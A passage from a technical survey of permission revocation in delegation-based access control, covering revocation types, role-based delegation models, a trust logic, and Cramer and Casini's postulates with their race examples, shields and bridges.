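The first half of a chain thus fixes an assignment, and the second half contains one literal from each clause. If the clauses are (a₁ or a₂ or a₃) and (not a₁ or a₂ or not a₃), a chain that has passed through "a₁ true" cannot go through "not a₁" in the second clause, because an earlier member has prohibited it. It can go through a₂ instead, provided that it also passed through "a₂ true". A good chain to the last principal therefore exists if and only if some assignment satisfies all the clauses. The graph needs at most ten principals for each clause, plus two, so the translation can be done quickly. Any fast general test for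 access could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

Deciding access takes much less time under the flawed definitions. Under the 2001 rule and that of Aucher and colleagues, the time grows with the square of the number of principals. Cramer and colleagues did not think this speed justified returning to definitions that can grant access to someone whom every chain has rejected. They looked instead for restrictions that would make the safe rule manageable.

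Limiting every chain to a fixed length m keeps the running time polynomial in the number of principals, n. The time grows no faster than nᵐ, but this may still be impractical. For 1,000 principals and a limit of six, nᵐ is 10¹⁸.

Another option is to arrange the principals in a tree, as in a company where everyone has one direct superior. Only the direct superior may grant a permission, but anyone higher up may prohibit it. Cramer and colleagues justify this difference by the speed of prohibiting, an advantage that Barka and Sandhu also saw in grant-independent revocation. Only one chain can lead to each principal, and checking it takes time at most proportional to the square of its length. The drawback is that B could not grant C a permission that C also gets from A. Since nobody can have two grantors, the question of dominance hardly arises.

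The third proposal leaves the graph unrestricted and treats most prohibitions as emergency measures. If A finds that C is misbehaving, A immediately prohibits C and reports the reasons to H. H then either issues its own prohibition against C or rejects the complaint, and in both cases A's prohibition is removed. Most of the time, only H's prohibitions are in force.

Prohibitions from H are easy to handle because H is at the start of every chain, so each one rules out its target on every route. The system can remove the target and search the remaining graph in the ordinary way, without remembering routes. The published method for updating everyone's access takes, at worst, time proportional to the cube of the number of principals. While a prohibition from somebody else is waiting for H's decision, the system faces the hard problem again. It has to use a solver made for such problems, and a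 request for access may have to wait.

Overriding prohibitions should avoid the extra computation for the same reason, whoever issues them. They cancel every grant to the target, so the chain a permission came through doesn't matter. The 2016 proof concerns only the predecessor-takes-precedence rule. If prohibitions can lapse, a system must still work out which issuers retain the right to override, but it can again do this by following entries from H and cancelling some of them, without comparing whole routes. The drawback is that overriding prohibitions give their issuers more power, since A could remove an agent that B had every right to appoint.

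### Systems without prohibitions

Resilience does not apply in access control systems that cannot express a prohibition, such as the framework in Firozabadi and Sergot's *Revocation in the privilege calculus*. In this framework, principals issue authority certificates that either permit access or delegate authority. The paper adopts the three dimensions of the 2001 classification for revoking these certificates. Propagation is straightforward to specify. Dominance can also be specified, but it raises further questions.

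The likely reason is that certificates only confer authority. Revoking one removes its effect but leaves no record against its holder, so anyone with the authority to issue a new certificate can do so. Adding negative certificates would not easily fix this where certificates are spread among their holders, because a holder has no reason to present one that forbids access. Whoever checks the request would have to find the prohibition independently, through a shared record or some other reliable means.

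## Role-based delegation: who is allowed to revoke

In System R, only the user who made a grant could revoke it. Many organizations instead manage permissions through *roles*, which are job functions or titles such as professor or project leader. An administrator, usually called the security officer, attaches permissions to a role and makes people members of it. Every member can use all of the role's permissions. Barka and Sandhu, in *A Role-Based Delegation Model and Some Extensions*, compare role delegation to a professor giving a secretary his office key to do some filing. In their model, the security officer appoints a role's *original members*, who can delegate the role by making people from other roles temporary members, called *delegated members*.

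A role can have several original members with equal standing. If one professor delegates the role to a secretary, the other professors also have an interest in how the secretary uses it, because they hold the role too.

### The delegator alone, or any original member

Under a grant-dependent rule, only the delegator can revoke a delegated role, while under a grant-independent rule, any original member of the role can. When Barka and Sandhu introduced the distinction, they at one point extended grant-independent revocation to "any member" of the role, which would include delegated members. Limiting it to original members is safer, because otherwise a misbehaving delegate could remove the other delegates.

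Barka and Sandhu's first model uses grant-independent revocation, mainly for simplicity, because the system can cancel a delegation without checking who made it. This also makes removal quick, but it may cause friction between colleagues.

Barka and Sandhu treat grant-dependent revocation as an extension of this model. It makes revocation easier to control, but the system must record who sponsored each delegated member and have rules for members with several sponsors and for sponsors who lose the role themselves. A system that keeps a grant graph already records every grantor, so it gains less from the simplicity of the grant-independent rule. In such a system, the choice is mostly between slow removal under the grant-dependent rule and conflict among colleagues under the grant-independent rule.

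A professor with a grudge could cancel a colleague's delegation every time the colleague made it. Because the model has no prohibitions, the colleague could immediately make it again, and nothing in the rules would end the dispute.

Barka and Sandhu also give every delegation a time limit, after which it ends automatically. If the delegator is not there to revoke it, a delegate who misuses the role keeps it only until the limit. However, the delegate can do great harm before then, and the delegator has to guess the right length in advance. If the limit is too short, the delegate may not finish the task.

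### Can a director remove a temporary project leader?

The choice becomes harder when some roles are senior to others. In a *role hierarchy*, a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. A director is therefore an *implicit* member of the project-leader role, even though no one appointed the director to it.

Barka and Sandhu gave two different answers about who may revoke a delegation in the same example. Alice, a project leader, delegates her role to Bob, a production engineer, and Frank is the director above them both. Barka's 2002 dissertation, which Sandhu supervised, allows any original member of Alice's role to revoke the delegation. Frank counts as an original member through his senior role, so he can remove Bob. *Role-Based Delegation Model/ Hierarchical Roles (RBDM1)*, by Barka and Sandhu (2004), allows only the delegator to revoke, so Frank cannot remove Bob.

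The later rule gives Alice control over her own delegate. But it is strange that a director cannot dismiss a temporary project leader. Barka and Sandhu acknowledge that letting other original members revoke the delegation would reduce the risk from a misbehaving delegate.

In both versions, Bob's delegation ends if Alice loses her membership of the project-leader role or if Bob loses his original role as an engineer. The security officer could therefore remove Bob indirectly by taking away either person's regular role. This is a drastic way to end a temporary delegation, especially if Alice has done nothing wrong.

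### John, Cathy, Mark, Lewis and David

Barka and Sandhu's models do not let a delegated member pass the role on. Zhang and colleagues allowed longer chains in their 2003 model, RDM2000. In their police example, John is the director. He delegates the role of leader of Project 1 to Cathy, who delegates the more junior role of collaborator on that project to Mark and Lewis. John also makes David a collaborator on Project 2:

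John → Cathy, Cathy → Mark, Cathy → Lewis, John → David

These delegations form a tree with John at the root. The route from John to each person is that person's *delegation path*. The table shows whom John and Cathy can revoke under each rule.

| Revoker | Grant-dependent | Grant-independent |
|---|---|---|
| John | Cathy, David | Cathy, David, Mark, Lewis |
| Cathy | Mark, Lewis | Mark, Lewis |

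The grant-dependent rule is the default in RDM2000, so anyone who can delegate a role can also take it back.

Suppose Mark transfers to another division and should lose the collaborator role immediately, but Cathy is away. Under the grant-independent rule, John can remove Mark and leave everyone else in place. Under the grant-dependent rule, John cannot revoke Mark directly. He can revoke Cathy with a global revocation, but this removes both Mark and Lewis.

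John can reach Mark in this way because RDM2000 treats the further revocations in a global revocation as grant-independent, even when the original revocation is grant-dependent. The grant-dependent rule limits where John can start a revocation but not how far it can spread.

John could also remove Mark in three steps. He first revokes Cathy locally and takes over her delegations to Mark and Lewis. This makes him Mark's delegator, so he can then revoke Mark. He then delegates the project-leader role to Cathy again. Lewis keeps his role but now has it from John, and Cathy is without hers in the meantime.

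### Colleagues or predecessors

In Zhang and colleagues' definition of grant-independent revocation, any original member of the delegating role may revoke, but their rules for authorizing revocations instead give this power to anyone earlier in the delegation path.

Cathy, acting as leader of Project 1, delegated a role to Mark. Deloris is an original member of the same project-leader role but played no part in the delegation. Under the definition, Deloris can revoke Mark, and so can John, who is an implicit original member through his senior role. Cathy is only a delegated member, so she cannot revoke Mark on this basis, but she can still do so as his delegator. If the power to revoke instead belongs to those earlier in the delegation path, John and Cathy can revoke Mark but Deloris cannot.

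The paper's list of permitted revokers for Mark contains John and Cathy, which agrees with the path version. The formal rule does not settle the matter because, as printed, it requires somebody to be in Mark's path but does not require that person to be the revoker. The omission is probably a mistake, especially since the explanation below the rule returns to the phrase "any original user".

The two descriptions may have come from different kinds of delegation. In Barka and Sandhu's first model, a role could be delegated only once, so there was nobody between the original member and the delegate. Besides the delegator, only the delegator's colleagues could sensibly revoke. In longer chains, the people above the delegator in the chain could too.

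The choice matters most when something is wrong higher up the chain. If John and Cathy are both absent, or both involved in Mark's misconduct, Deloris can act only if original membership is enough. The path version stops Cathy's colleagues from interfering with her decisions, but it also prevents anyone outside the chain from stepping in. The person at the root can still remove anyone below, however long the chain, as a human in charge of many layers of AI agents would need to do.

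The path version is simple in RDM2000 because each delegated membership has only one path. In a grant graph, someone may be earlier in one path to the target but absent from another. Such a system would need a rule for whether one path through the revoker is enough to permit revocation. Ruan and Varadharajan's ranking of grantors and the 2001 test of independence led to different results on a similar question about prohibitions.

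### The eight types in RDM2000

Like Bertino and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues call global revocations *cascading* and local ones *noncascading*. Their eight types combine four effects with two rules about who may revoke. The table shows the effects when John revokes Cathy's project-leader role, in a variant of the example where he has also delegated the director role to her.

| Type of revocation | Grant-dependent | Grant-independent | Effect |
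|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noncascading | WNDR | WNIR | Cathy loses the project-leader role |
| Strong noncascading | SNDR | SNIR | Cathy loses the project-leader and director roles |
| Weak cascading | WCDR | WCIR | Cathy loses the project-leader role; Mark and Lewis lose theirs |
| Strong cascading | SCDR | SCIR | Cathy loses both roles; Mark and Lewis lose theirs |

In RDM2000, a "strong" revocation also removes the target from more senior roles, whereas in the 2001 sense it also removes grants from grantors who depend on the revoker. The RDM2000 meaning makes sense in a hierarchy because if Cathy lost the project-leader role but remained a director, she would still have all the permissions of a project leader.

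The 2001 meaning is of little use in RDM2000, which does not let anyone delegate a role to an existing member. Cathy therefore cannot receive the project-leader role from two people. She can still get its permissions from a second source, but that source is a senior role rather than another grantor.

A strong revocation in RDM2000 can also fail where a weak one would succeed. The system checks separately whether John may remove Cathy from each senior role. Zhang and colleagues warn that if one of these removals fails, the whole revocation may have no effect, and Cathy could then keep even the role that John was allowed to revoke. If the revocation is urgent, it might be better to request the weak revocation first and deal with the senior roles afterwards.

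### Other meanings of "strong"

Barka and Sandhu use "strong" for a revocation that spreads in the opposite direction, down the role hierarchy. When Alice takes the project-leader role back from Bob, he also loses the junior roles that came with it. The revocation has to exclude roles he holds in his own right. Otherwise, Alice would also remove Bob from his regular engineer role, which is junior to the one she delegated to him.

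Their model does contain something close to the 2001 meaning, but they discuss it as part of cascading revocation. Suppose Alice and another project leader, Dave, have both delegated the role to Bob. If Alice revokes her delegation, Bob keeps the role through Dave. But if Dave's membership came from Alice, Bob also loses the role he got from Dave. Dave is then a grantor who depends on the revoker, just as E depends on A in the running example. But this case is hard to reconcile with the rest of their model, because Dave would be a delegated member with no right to delegate the role to Bob.

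Two later models define strong revocation differently again. *A delegation model for extended RBAC* (Ben-Ghorbel-Talbi, Cuppens and colleagues, 2010) defines it as revoking all other delegations to the same person. This is closer to an overriding revocation, because it makes no exception for independent grantors. *Delegation Management Modeling in a Security Policy based Environment* (Abassi and Guemara El Fatmi, 2013) ranks the grantors and lets a strong revocation cancel permissions granted by anyone the revoker outranks. It defines this ranking separately, so a grantor's rank need not depend on who delegated to whom.

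| Source | What a strong revocation also removes |
|---|---|
| The 2001 classification | Grants to the target from grantors who depend on the revoker |
| Zhang and colleagues | The target's delegated memberships of more senior roles |
| Barka and Sandhu | Memberships of junior roles that came with the delegated role |
| Ben-Ghorbel-Talbi and colleagues | All other delegations to the target |
| Abassi and Guemara El Fatmi | Permissions from grantors whom the revoker outranks |

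Anyone who specifies a "strong" revocation for a new system should state exactly what it removes, because an engineer who followed RDM2000 would look for senior roles and might leave a second grant from a dependent grantor in place.

### Filling the gap after a local revocation

If John revokes Cathy locally, Mark and Lewis should keep their roles. But their delegation paths still run through Cathy, who is no longer a project leader. Zhang and colleagues call this a "hole" in the tree. They suggest that the revoker fill it by taking over the target's delegations, so that the remaining tree becomes:

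John → Mark, John → Lewis, John → David

This resembles the replacement grants in a weak local delete. Grant dependency complicates this, because the revoker may not be the person who delegated to the target. Suppose Mark has passed his role to another officer, and Deloris revokes Mark locally as an original member of the project-leader role. If she takes over his delegation, the officer's path begins with her instead of John, and John loses any power to revoke that depends on being earlier in the path. A safer rule might give the delegation to the nearest remaining person above Mark, here Cathy, no matter who revoked him.

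Taking over a delegation also shortens the path, which can weaken a limit on delegation. RDM2000 lets an organization set a maximum number of steps. If the limit is two, a member two steps from the root cannot delegate further. Once a local revocation removes the person in between, that member is one step from the root and may gain the power to delegate, if the other rules allow it. A system could avoid this by keeping each member's old step count after the takeover.

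Zhang and colleagues left open what should happen to the delegation tree if the security officer removes John's original membership, which is at its root. In Barka and Sandhu's framework, everyone who received the role through the removed member loses it. If the organization wanted to keep the rest of the tree, someone outside the tree would have to take over John's delegations.

### Eager and lazy enforcement

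A global revocation of Cathy's membership must also revoke Mark's and Lewis's. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to do this. An *eager* system searches the delegation paths and cancels all three memberships as soon as it has authorized John's request. A *lazy* system cancels only Cathy's membership at first. When Mark next tries to activate his role, the system checks every membership in his delegation path, finds that Cathy's is no longer valid, and refuses.

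They considered eager enforcement difficult in a distributed system because of the computation involved. The lazy method spreads this work out and avoids searching for people who never try to use their roles again. Their prototype, a web application for the police, checks for cascading revocations when a user selects roles at the start of a session.

Lazy enforcement makes it especially important that someone takes over a revoked user's delegations after a local revocation. If John revokes Cathy locally but nobody takes over her delegations, Mark's path still contains an invalid membership. A system that refuses every such path would lock Mark out, so the local revocation would have the effect of a global one.

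Lazy enforcement leaves Mark's membership in the record after John has revoked Cathy. Zhang and colleagues claim that this delay does not make timing attacks possible, because the system checks the path whenever Mark activates the role. This is right for any activation after the revocation, so Mark cannot gain anything by acting before the system updates his entry.

The claim is less convincing if Mark activated the role before the revocation. Under the model's access rule, a user may use a permission if the role is active in the current session and includes that permission. The rule does not require the system to check the delegation path again. If Mark activates the role at nine o'clock and John revokes Cathy at ten, Mark could continue to use it until the session ends. Eager enforcement has the same problem if it changes the record without closing active sessions. The system could close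 this gap by checking the path at every request. That should take little computation where the organization limits chains to a few steps, if the system can always reach the current records.

### Do any of these models combine all four distinctions?

Zhang and colleagues mention propagation, dominance, resilience and grant dependency together, but their model leaves out resilience. For example, John can revoke a role from Mark, but he cannot stop Cathy from delegating it to Mark again. Barka and Sandhu come close to a complete list in the 2002 dissertation, which summarizes the three distinctions from 2001 in one chapter and defines grant dependency in another, but does not combine them into a single classification.

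Abassi and Guemara El Fatmi have sixteen types, the number that four two-way distinctions would produce, but only two of their four distinctions are the same. They keep propagation and dominance, set resilience aside because they consider only positive permissions, and do not include grant dependency. In place of these they add two others:

- *Monotonicity* depends on whether the grantor kept the permission when delegating it. If so, revocation deletes the recipient's permission. If the grantor gave it up, revocation hands it back.
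- *Multiplicity* is whether the revocation affects one recipient or everyone who received the permission in the same delegation.

They also classify revocations by what triggers them, such as a request from the grantor, an expired time limit or the grantor's own loss of the permission. They do not combine this with the other distinctions, because only a request lets the grantor choose the type of revocation, while the other triggers work automatically.

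The model by Ben-Ghorbel-Talbi and colleagues has more of the necessary parts. They list propagation, dominance and grant dependency among the features it can express, and it also has prohibitions, which can make a revocation resilient.

Combining all four distinctions would also require a rule about who may lift a prohibition. Suppose any original member may prohibit a delegate. If only the member who issued the prohibition can lift it, one professor could permanently block a colleague's assistant. If any original member can lift it, the revocation is resilient only until another member disagrees. Letting somebody more senior decide would avoid both problems, but then different people would hold the powers to revoke and restore.

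## Reasons for revoking, and four tests of whether a scheme behaves

The right type of revocation depends on the reason for revoking. An employee who changes posts, for example, calls for a different type from one who abuses a permission. Hagström and colleagues used cases like these to explain their eight types, but their definitions describe only what happens to the grants. Ambrossio (2017) points out in *Non-Monotonic Logics for Access Control* that researchers usually gave reasons for the different types but defined them with no systematic link to those reasons. A type could therefore fail to serve the purpose given for it.

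Researchers have tried two ways of checking for this. One is to express the reasons for revoking in a formal logic and compare what follows from them with what the revocations do. The other is to list a few simple requirements that any sensible set of revocations should meet.

### Trust as a condition in the procedure

Aucher and colleagues took the first approach in 2011 by adding beliefs about trust to their logic of delegation. The formula Bᵢ t(j, (a, o)) means that i trusts j to perform action a on object o. A program checking a request accepts a rooted chain only if it trusts everyone in the chain. Because each principal has its own beliefs about whom to trust, two programs can reach different answers on the same request.

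They then wrote a single revocation procedure whose effect depends on whom the revoker trusts. Suppose H moves A to another task but still trusts A. H deletes its grant to A, which also deletes A's grants to C and E because A has no other chain. H then issues replacements only to agents it trusts. H could therefore keep C and drop E in one operation, which none of the standard local or global types allows. If H distrusts A, the procedure instead removes the agents below A that H does not trust.

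The printed procedure has two faults. When H distrusts A, the procedure cancels grants to A from dependent grantors whom H trusts, but according to the accompanying explanation it should cancel grants from those whom H does not trust. It also has no instructions for a revoker with no opinion of the target. In that case, it removes only H's grant to A, so A's grants to C and E stay in the record with no authority behind them.

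### Four reasons and the revocations they call for

Having no opinion is a separate reason for revoking in Trust Delegation Logic, which Cramer, Ambrossio and Van Hertum (2015) introduced in *A Logic of Trust for Reasoning about Delegation and Revocation*. Ambrossio illustrates it with four cases in which a user revokes a colleague's permission:

- The colleague has leaked information. The user distrusts both the colleague and the grants that the colleague has made, and wants to stop others from restoring the permission. This calls for a global resilient prohibition.
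- The colleague is about to join a rival company but has never misused the permission. The user wants to block the colleague and keep the colleague's earlier grants, so the prohibition should be local and resilient.
- The user hears a rumour that the colleague took a bribe. The user tells the others about it and makes a global non-resilient prohibition, so that anyone who finds the rumour to be false can grant the permission again.
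- While reviewing old grants, the user finds one to somebody they do not remember. A weak global delete withdraws the user's own support and leaves other people's grants to that person in place.

In the first three cases, the user makes a predecessor-takes-precedence prohibition and, if they have the right to, an overriding one as well. Making both is useful because the first prohibition remains in force if the user later loses the right to override.

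The logic separates these cases by using two grades of belief. Someone who *believes* a statement has a justification for it but accepts that the justification may be wrong. Someone who *strongly believes* it considers the justification correct. If B stands for belief, K for strong belief and Tⱼ for "j is trustworthy", i can have five attitudes to j:

| Attitude | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Strong trust | Kᵢ Tⱼ |
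| Weak trust | Bᵢ Tⱼ without Kᵢ Tⱼ |
| Lack of trust | neither Bᵢ Tⱼ nor Bᵢ ¬Tⱼ |
| Weak distrust | Bᵢ ¬Tⱼ without Kᵢ ¬Tⱼ |
| Strong distrust | Kᵢ ¬Tⱼ |

The difference between weak trust and lack of trust does not affect the choice of revocation, so four levels remain.

The user distrusts what the colleague leaving for a rival may do next, but not what the colleague has already done. The logic therefore has separate levels of trust for the target now and for its earlier grants. Four levels of each would give sixteen combinations, but the logic allows only ten, because trust in a principal's earlier judgments must be at least as high as trust in the principal now. The table shows which action each combination calls for.

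| View of the target now | Trusts its earlier grants | Has no view of them | Weakly distrusts them | Strongly distrusts them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong trust | Grant the permission | – | – | – |
| Lack of trust | Weak local delete | Weak global delete | – | – |
| Weak distrust | Local non-resilient prohibition | Weak global delete and local non-resilient prohibition | Global non-resilient prohibition | – |
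| Strong distrust | Local resilient prohibition | Weak global delete and local resilient prohibition | Global non-resilient and local resilient prohibitions | Global resilient prohibition |

The revoker's view of the target determines how firmly the revocation blocks later grants, and the revoker's view of the target's earlier grants determines how far the revocation spreads.

One of the six excluded combinations could matter in practice. Suppose A made bad grants because of a software fault, and H has since repaired the fault. H now trusts A, but not the grants A made before the repair. The logic cannot express this, and the 2015 framework has no single action for it. If H revokes A and then grants the permission again, A's old grants become active again, so H would have to deal with C and E separately.

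### From trust to access

In Trust Delegation Logic, a grant is a public announcement of trust. A delete withdraws the announcement, and a prohibition announces distrust. Trust can pass along a chain, so if H trusts A to judge others and A trusts C, then H implicitly trusts C, even if H has never heard of C. A principal has access if and only if the source of authority strongly trusts it, explicitly or through others.

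A prohibition interrupts this process. Suppose A has announced that it distrusts D, but A also trusts C, who trusts D. A now has reasons both to trust and to distrust D, and under the logic A can conclude neither. Trust in D cannot reach H through A, but it can still reach H through B if B has also granted the permission to C. A predecessor-takes-precedence prohibition has this effect.

An overriding prohibition has to stop trust in the target from reaching H by any route. The issuer therefore declares that H itself should distrust the target, which works only if H has given the issuer, directly or through others, the right to say so. A simpler version, in which H and those below it accept the issuer's distrust, would give the wrong result when that right is withdrawn. Suppose that H gives A the right to override, A passes it to E, and E uses it to block C. If H then takes the right away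 from A, E loses it too. E's prohibition should lapse, and C should regain access through A's ordinary grant. In the simpler version, A would still trust E's judgment about whom to distrust, so A's grant to C would remain blocked.

The main theorem is that the logic and the 2015 framework agree on which principals have access. If each action in any valid sequence of grants and revocations is replaced with an announcement of the reason for it, a principal has access under the framework's rules for the graph if and only if the logic can derive its access from the announcements. Ambrossio sketches the proof and adds that the agreement would fail if any one of the framework's five changes to the 2001 definitions were dropped.

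The theorem does not cover circular uses of the right to override, such as A and B each taking it from the other. *Distributed Autoepistemic Logic* (2023) describes a similar circle involving access itself. A single prohibition can also undermine itself. Suppose the right to override passes from H to A, from A to C and from C to D, and D uses it to take the right away from A. If the prohibition works, D loses the authority to make it, but if it doesn't, D keeps that authority. Ambrossio's remedy is to stop principals from taking the right to override away from anyone on whom their own right depends.

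The agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same researchers designed both the logic and the framework. Cramer, who also led the 2015 work, and Casini later acknowledged that the logic is very complex and involves many debatable choices. It is therefore unclear whether the logic captures what people expect from a revocation. They also found a fault in the framework that the theorem had not revealed.

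### Four postulates

Cramer and Casini therefore tried a simpler approach in 2017. They borrowed the *axiomatic method* from social choice theory, where researchers state desirable properties of voting systems and prove which systems have them. Cramer and Casini call these properties postulates.

Π is a *profile*, a list of grants and revocations in the order they happened. A framework is a function F that takes a profile and gives the set of principals who have access at the end of it. Π ⊕ ⟨a⟩ is the profile Π followed by one more action, a.

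*Locality* concerns local revocations. If someone locally revokes j's permission, nobody else's access may change:

F(Π ⊕ ⟨local revocation of j⟩) ∪ {j} = F(Π) ∪ {j}

Adding j to both sides means that the postulate ignores what happens to j.

*Resilience Indifference* compares two revocations that differ only in resilience. Resilience matters only if somebody later makes a grant, so when the revocation is the last action, both must have the same result:

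F(Π ⊕ ⟨non-resilient revocation⟩) = F(Π ⊕ ⟨resilient revocation⟩)

*Access from Revocation* requires that no revocation give anyone access, unless it takes away the right to make overriding revocations. For every other revocation a:

F(Π ⊕ ⟨a⟩) ⊆ F(Π)

The exception lets prohibitions lapse along with their issuer's right to make them.

*Timing Indifference* concerns two consecutive actions, a₁ and a₂. Except in certain cases, swapping them must not change who has access, whatever happens before or afterwards:

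F(Π₁ ⊕ ⟨a₁, a₂⟩ ⊕ Π₂) = F(Π₁ ⊕ ⟨a₂, a₁⟩ ⊕ Π₂)

The exceptions follow from the meanings of "local" and "non-resilient". A local revocation of A leaves the grants A has made in place, so it matters whether A makes a grant before or after the revocation. A non-resilient revocation of A cancels earlier grants to A but not later ones, so it matters when others make grants to A. The table lists every case in which the order may matter.

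| Revocation of A | Other actions whose order may matter |
|---|---|
| Global and resilient | None |
| Global and non-resilient | Actions that target A |
| Local and resilient | Actions by A |
| Local and non-resilient | Actions by A or that target A |

If both actions are revocations, the order may matter if either one allows it. The order of two grants must never matter.

### Two races

The 2001 classification fails Timing Indifference in several ways. Cramer and Casini give two examples, both of which are easy to adapt to H and its agents.

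For the first, take the running example before E has made its grant to C:

H → A, H → B, A → C, A → E, C → D

E is about to grant the permission to C. At the same time, A is about to revoke E with a strong global delete.

If A acts first, E loses its only rooted chain and can no longer make a valid grant. C and D keep access through A's own grant to C.

If E acts first, the running example is complete. As before, A's strong global delete of E removes both E's grant to C and A's, so C and D lose access because E acted a moment earlier.

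Timing Indifference rules this out. A's revocation is global, so any permission E grants should be revoked along with E's own, whether E grants it just before or just after the revocation. The revocation is also non-resilient, but this should make the order matter only for grants to E.

An agent could exploit the fault. If E expects to lose its permission, it can make a last-minute grant to C so that C and D lose theirs too. C does not need the grant and may not know about it.

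The second race involves two revocations. Suppose that the record contains only one chain:

H → A → C → D

A is about to withdraw its grant to C with a weak global delete. H is about to block C with a strong local prohibition, which should not affect D's access.

If H acts first, its prohibition makes A's grant to C and C's grant to D inactive. Because the revocation is local, H issues D a replacement grant. When A then deletes its grant to C, D keeps the permission because it now comes directly from H.

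If A acts first, its grant to C and C's grant to D are both deleted, so D loses access. When H then prohibits C, there is nothing left to replace, and D stays without access.

Hagström and colleagues intended a delete to leave no trace of the deleted grant. But when H acts first, a trace remains, since D has access only because of the grant that A has withdrawn.

Cramer and Casini warn that faults in the 2001 framework can pose security risks, because many of them let a principal have access that the revocation was meant to remove. The second race does this. The first is over-revocation, since C and D lose access they should have kept, but it is still a security problem if an agent can cause it deliberately.

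### Would a fixed order help?

A system could settle such races by deciding which action counts as first. Systems that keep copies of their records on several machines need a rule for this because two actions can be *concurrent*, with neither taken in knowledge of the other. *GUARDTs* (2026) describes a decentralized system that gives the same results as a centralized one if nothing is concurrent with a revocation.

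*On Extend-Only Directed Posets and Derived Byzantine-Tolerant Replicated Data Types (Extended Version)* (2023) orders revocations before other concurrent actions. Among actions of the same kind, those by higher-ranked users come first, and a fixed but arbitrary rule settles remaining ties. *Towards System-Oriented Formal Verification of Local-First Access Control* (2026) also applies revocations to concurrent actions. Otherwise, a user who had lost a permission could backdate an action to before the revocation.

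Such a rule would solve the first race. A's revocation would always come before E's grant, so C and D would keep access. It would not solve the second, where both actions are revocations. If H ranks above A, H's prohibition would come first and D would keep access. This outcome would be predictable but still wrong by Cramer and Casini's standard, because the fault lies in how the 2001 rules carry out a local revocation.

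### Which frameworks pass

The 2001 classification counts as two frameworks here, because its results depend on whether grants or prohibitions take precedence. Cramer and Casini report these results:

| Framework | Locality | Resilience Indifference | Access from Revocation | Timing Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, negative precedence | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 2001, positive precedence | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
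| 2015 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 2017 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Under negative precedence, the 2001 framework fails Resilience Indifference because its rules don't allow a prohibition to become inactive. The same restriction caused the inconsistency over B's prohibition of A. Allowing prohibitions to become inactive would be enough to pass this test.

The 2015 framework no longer has the fault in the first race, and all its global revocations pass Timing Indifference. Only its local revocations fail the test. According to Cramer and Casini, they still behave like the 2001 local revocations in the second race.

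The 2015 rules as Ambrossio prints them give a different result, because a local revocation reissues every grant the target has made, including inactive ones, in the revoker's name. If A first deletes its grant to C, C's grant to D becomes inactive but stays in the record. When H then prohibits C locally, H reissues that grant and D regains access. D ends up with access whether A or H acts first, but here H's revocation of C has given D access, which violates both Locality and Access from Revocation.

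The disagreement comes from two meanings of local revocation. In Trust Delegation Logic, H's local prohibition of C includes an announcement that H trusts C's earlier choices, so H vouches for D regardless of what A does. Under Locality, H leaves D as it was. The second meaning seems safer, because H may know nothing about D. If H wants D to have the permission independently of A, H can grant it directly.

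### Shields

Cramer and Casini built their framework in three stages. The first has only global revocations, which are resilient wherever that makes sense. The second adds non-resilient prohibitions and the third adds local revocations, and each addition needs a new device.

The 2015 framework used time stamps to tell which grants came after a non-resilient prohibition. Cramer and Casini considered this more information than the system needs, because the order matters only between a non-resilient prohibition and a grant to the same target. They replaced the time stamps with *shields*. A shield links a grant to an earlier non-resilient prohibition and stops that prohibition from cancelling the grant.

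Suppose A, B and E have all granted the permission to C, and H has given A the right to override. A makes an overriding, non-resilient prohibition against C. All three grants become inactive, and C and D lose access. B then investigates and grants C the permission again. The system adds a shield that protects B's new grant from A's prohibition, so C and D regain access through B. The older grants from A and E have no shield and remain inactive.

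### Bridges

The second race arises because H's replacement grant to D does not depend on A, whereas D's original permission did. A *bridge* avoids this by standing in for the revoked agent without changing what its grants depend on. It is an extra point in the graph that can pass on authority but cannot act. When H locally prohibits C, the system takes three steps:

1. It copies every grant and prohibition that C has made, with the bridge as the issuer.
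2. It copies every grant and prohibition that others have directed at C, with the bridge as the target.
3. It records H's prohibition against C, but not against the bridge.

The chain to D now runs through the bridge:

H → A → bridge → D

C has lost access, while D keeps it and still depends on A. Later grants to C, and later global revocations of C, also apply to the bridge. If A now withdraws its grant with a weak global delete, the bridge loses its support and D loses access. If A acts before H, the bridge has no support from the start and D again has no access, so the order in which A and H act no longer matters.

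C cannot use the bridge to make new grants, because the system copies only what C had issued before the revocation. Copying C's prohibitions also matters, because removing C could otherwise restore access to an agent that C had blocked.

The bridge works only while the prohibition that created it is active. If H lifts the prohibition, C returns to its old place in the chain, and there are no replacement grants to clean up. Bridges also avoid the misleading record that replacement grants leave, because the record still shows that D's permission came through C.

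### What passing the tests shows

Cramer and Casini chose the postulates to express some of their expectations, and they do not claim that the four together determine a single framework. A system that records every grant and ignores every revocation would pass all four tests, although nobody could ever lose a permission. It satisfies Locality because a local revocation changes nobody's access. Resilient and non-resilient revocations have the same effect because neither does anything. No revocation gives anyone access, and the order of actions makes no difference.

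A designer would therefore need at least one more requirement, for example that an overriding revocation, made by someone with the right to make it, always leaves its target without access. Cramer and Casini suggest that future work look for further postulates and try to prove which frameworks satisfy a given set. Until then, a failure is more informative than a pass because it reveals a specific conflict between the rules and what their designers say the revocations mean, as the second race did for the 2015 framework.

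Some designers may also reject the Timing Indifference postulate, under which the order of two grants must not matter. Suppose C grants the permission to D before C has it, and A then grants it to C. D would have access if the grants had come in the opposite order, so D must have access here too. The system must therefore store C's premature grant and activate it as soon as C receives the authority to make it. A system that rejects grants from principals without a rooted chain, as the connectivity property requires, cannot satisfy this postulate.

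If a system stores premature grants, an agent with no authority could prepare grants to any number of others, and all of them would take effect as soon as someone gave that agent the delegation right. Whoever grants that right would need to see the waiting grants first. A designer could instead keep the connectivity property and require Timing Indifference only when at least one of the two actions is a revocation. Even then, an attempted grant that the system rejected would have to count as no action.

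The proofs also concern a simplified system. Every action takes effect at once and has a definite place in a single list. F gives only the principals who have access, so it does not cover work that an agent has already started when it loses the permission. The postulates also do not limit how long the system may take to work out who has access, so passing the tests does not make the framework fast enough to use. The 2017 framework keeps the safe rule for predecessor-takes-precedence prohibitions, for which Cramer and colleagues had proved in 2016 that deciding access is NP-complete.

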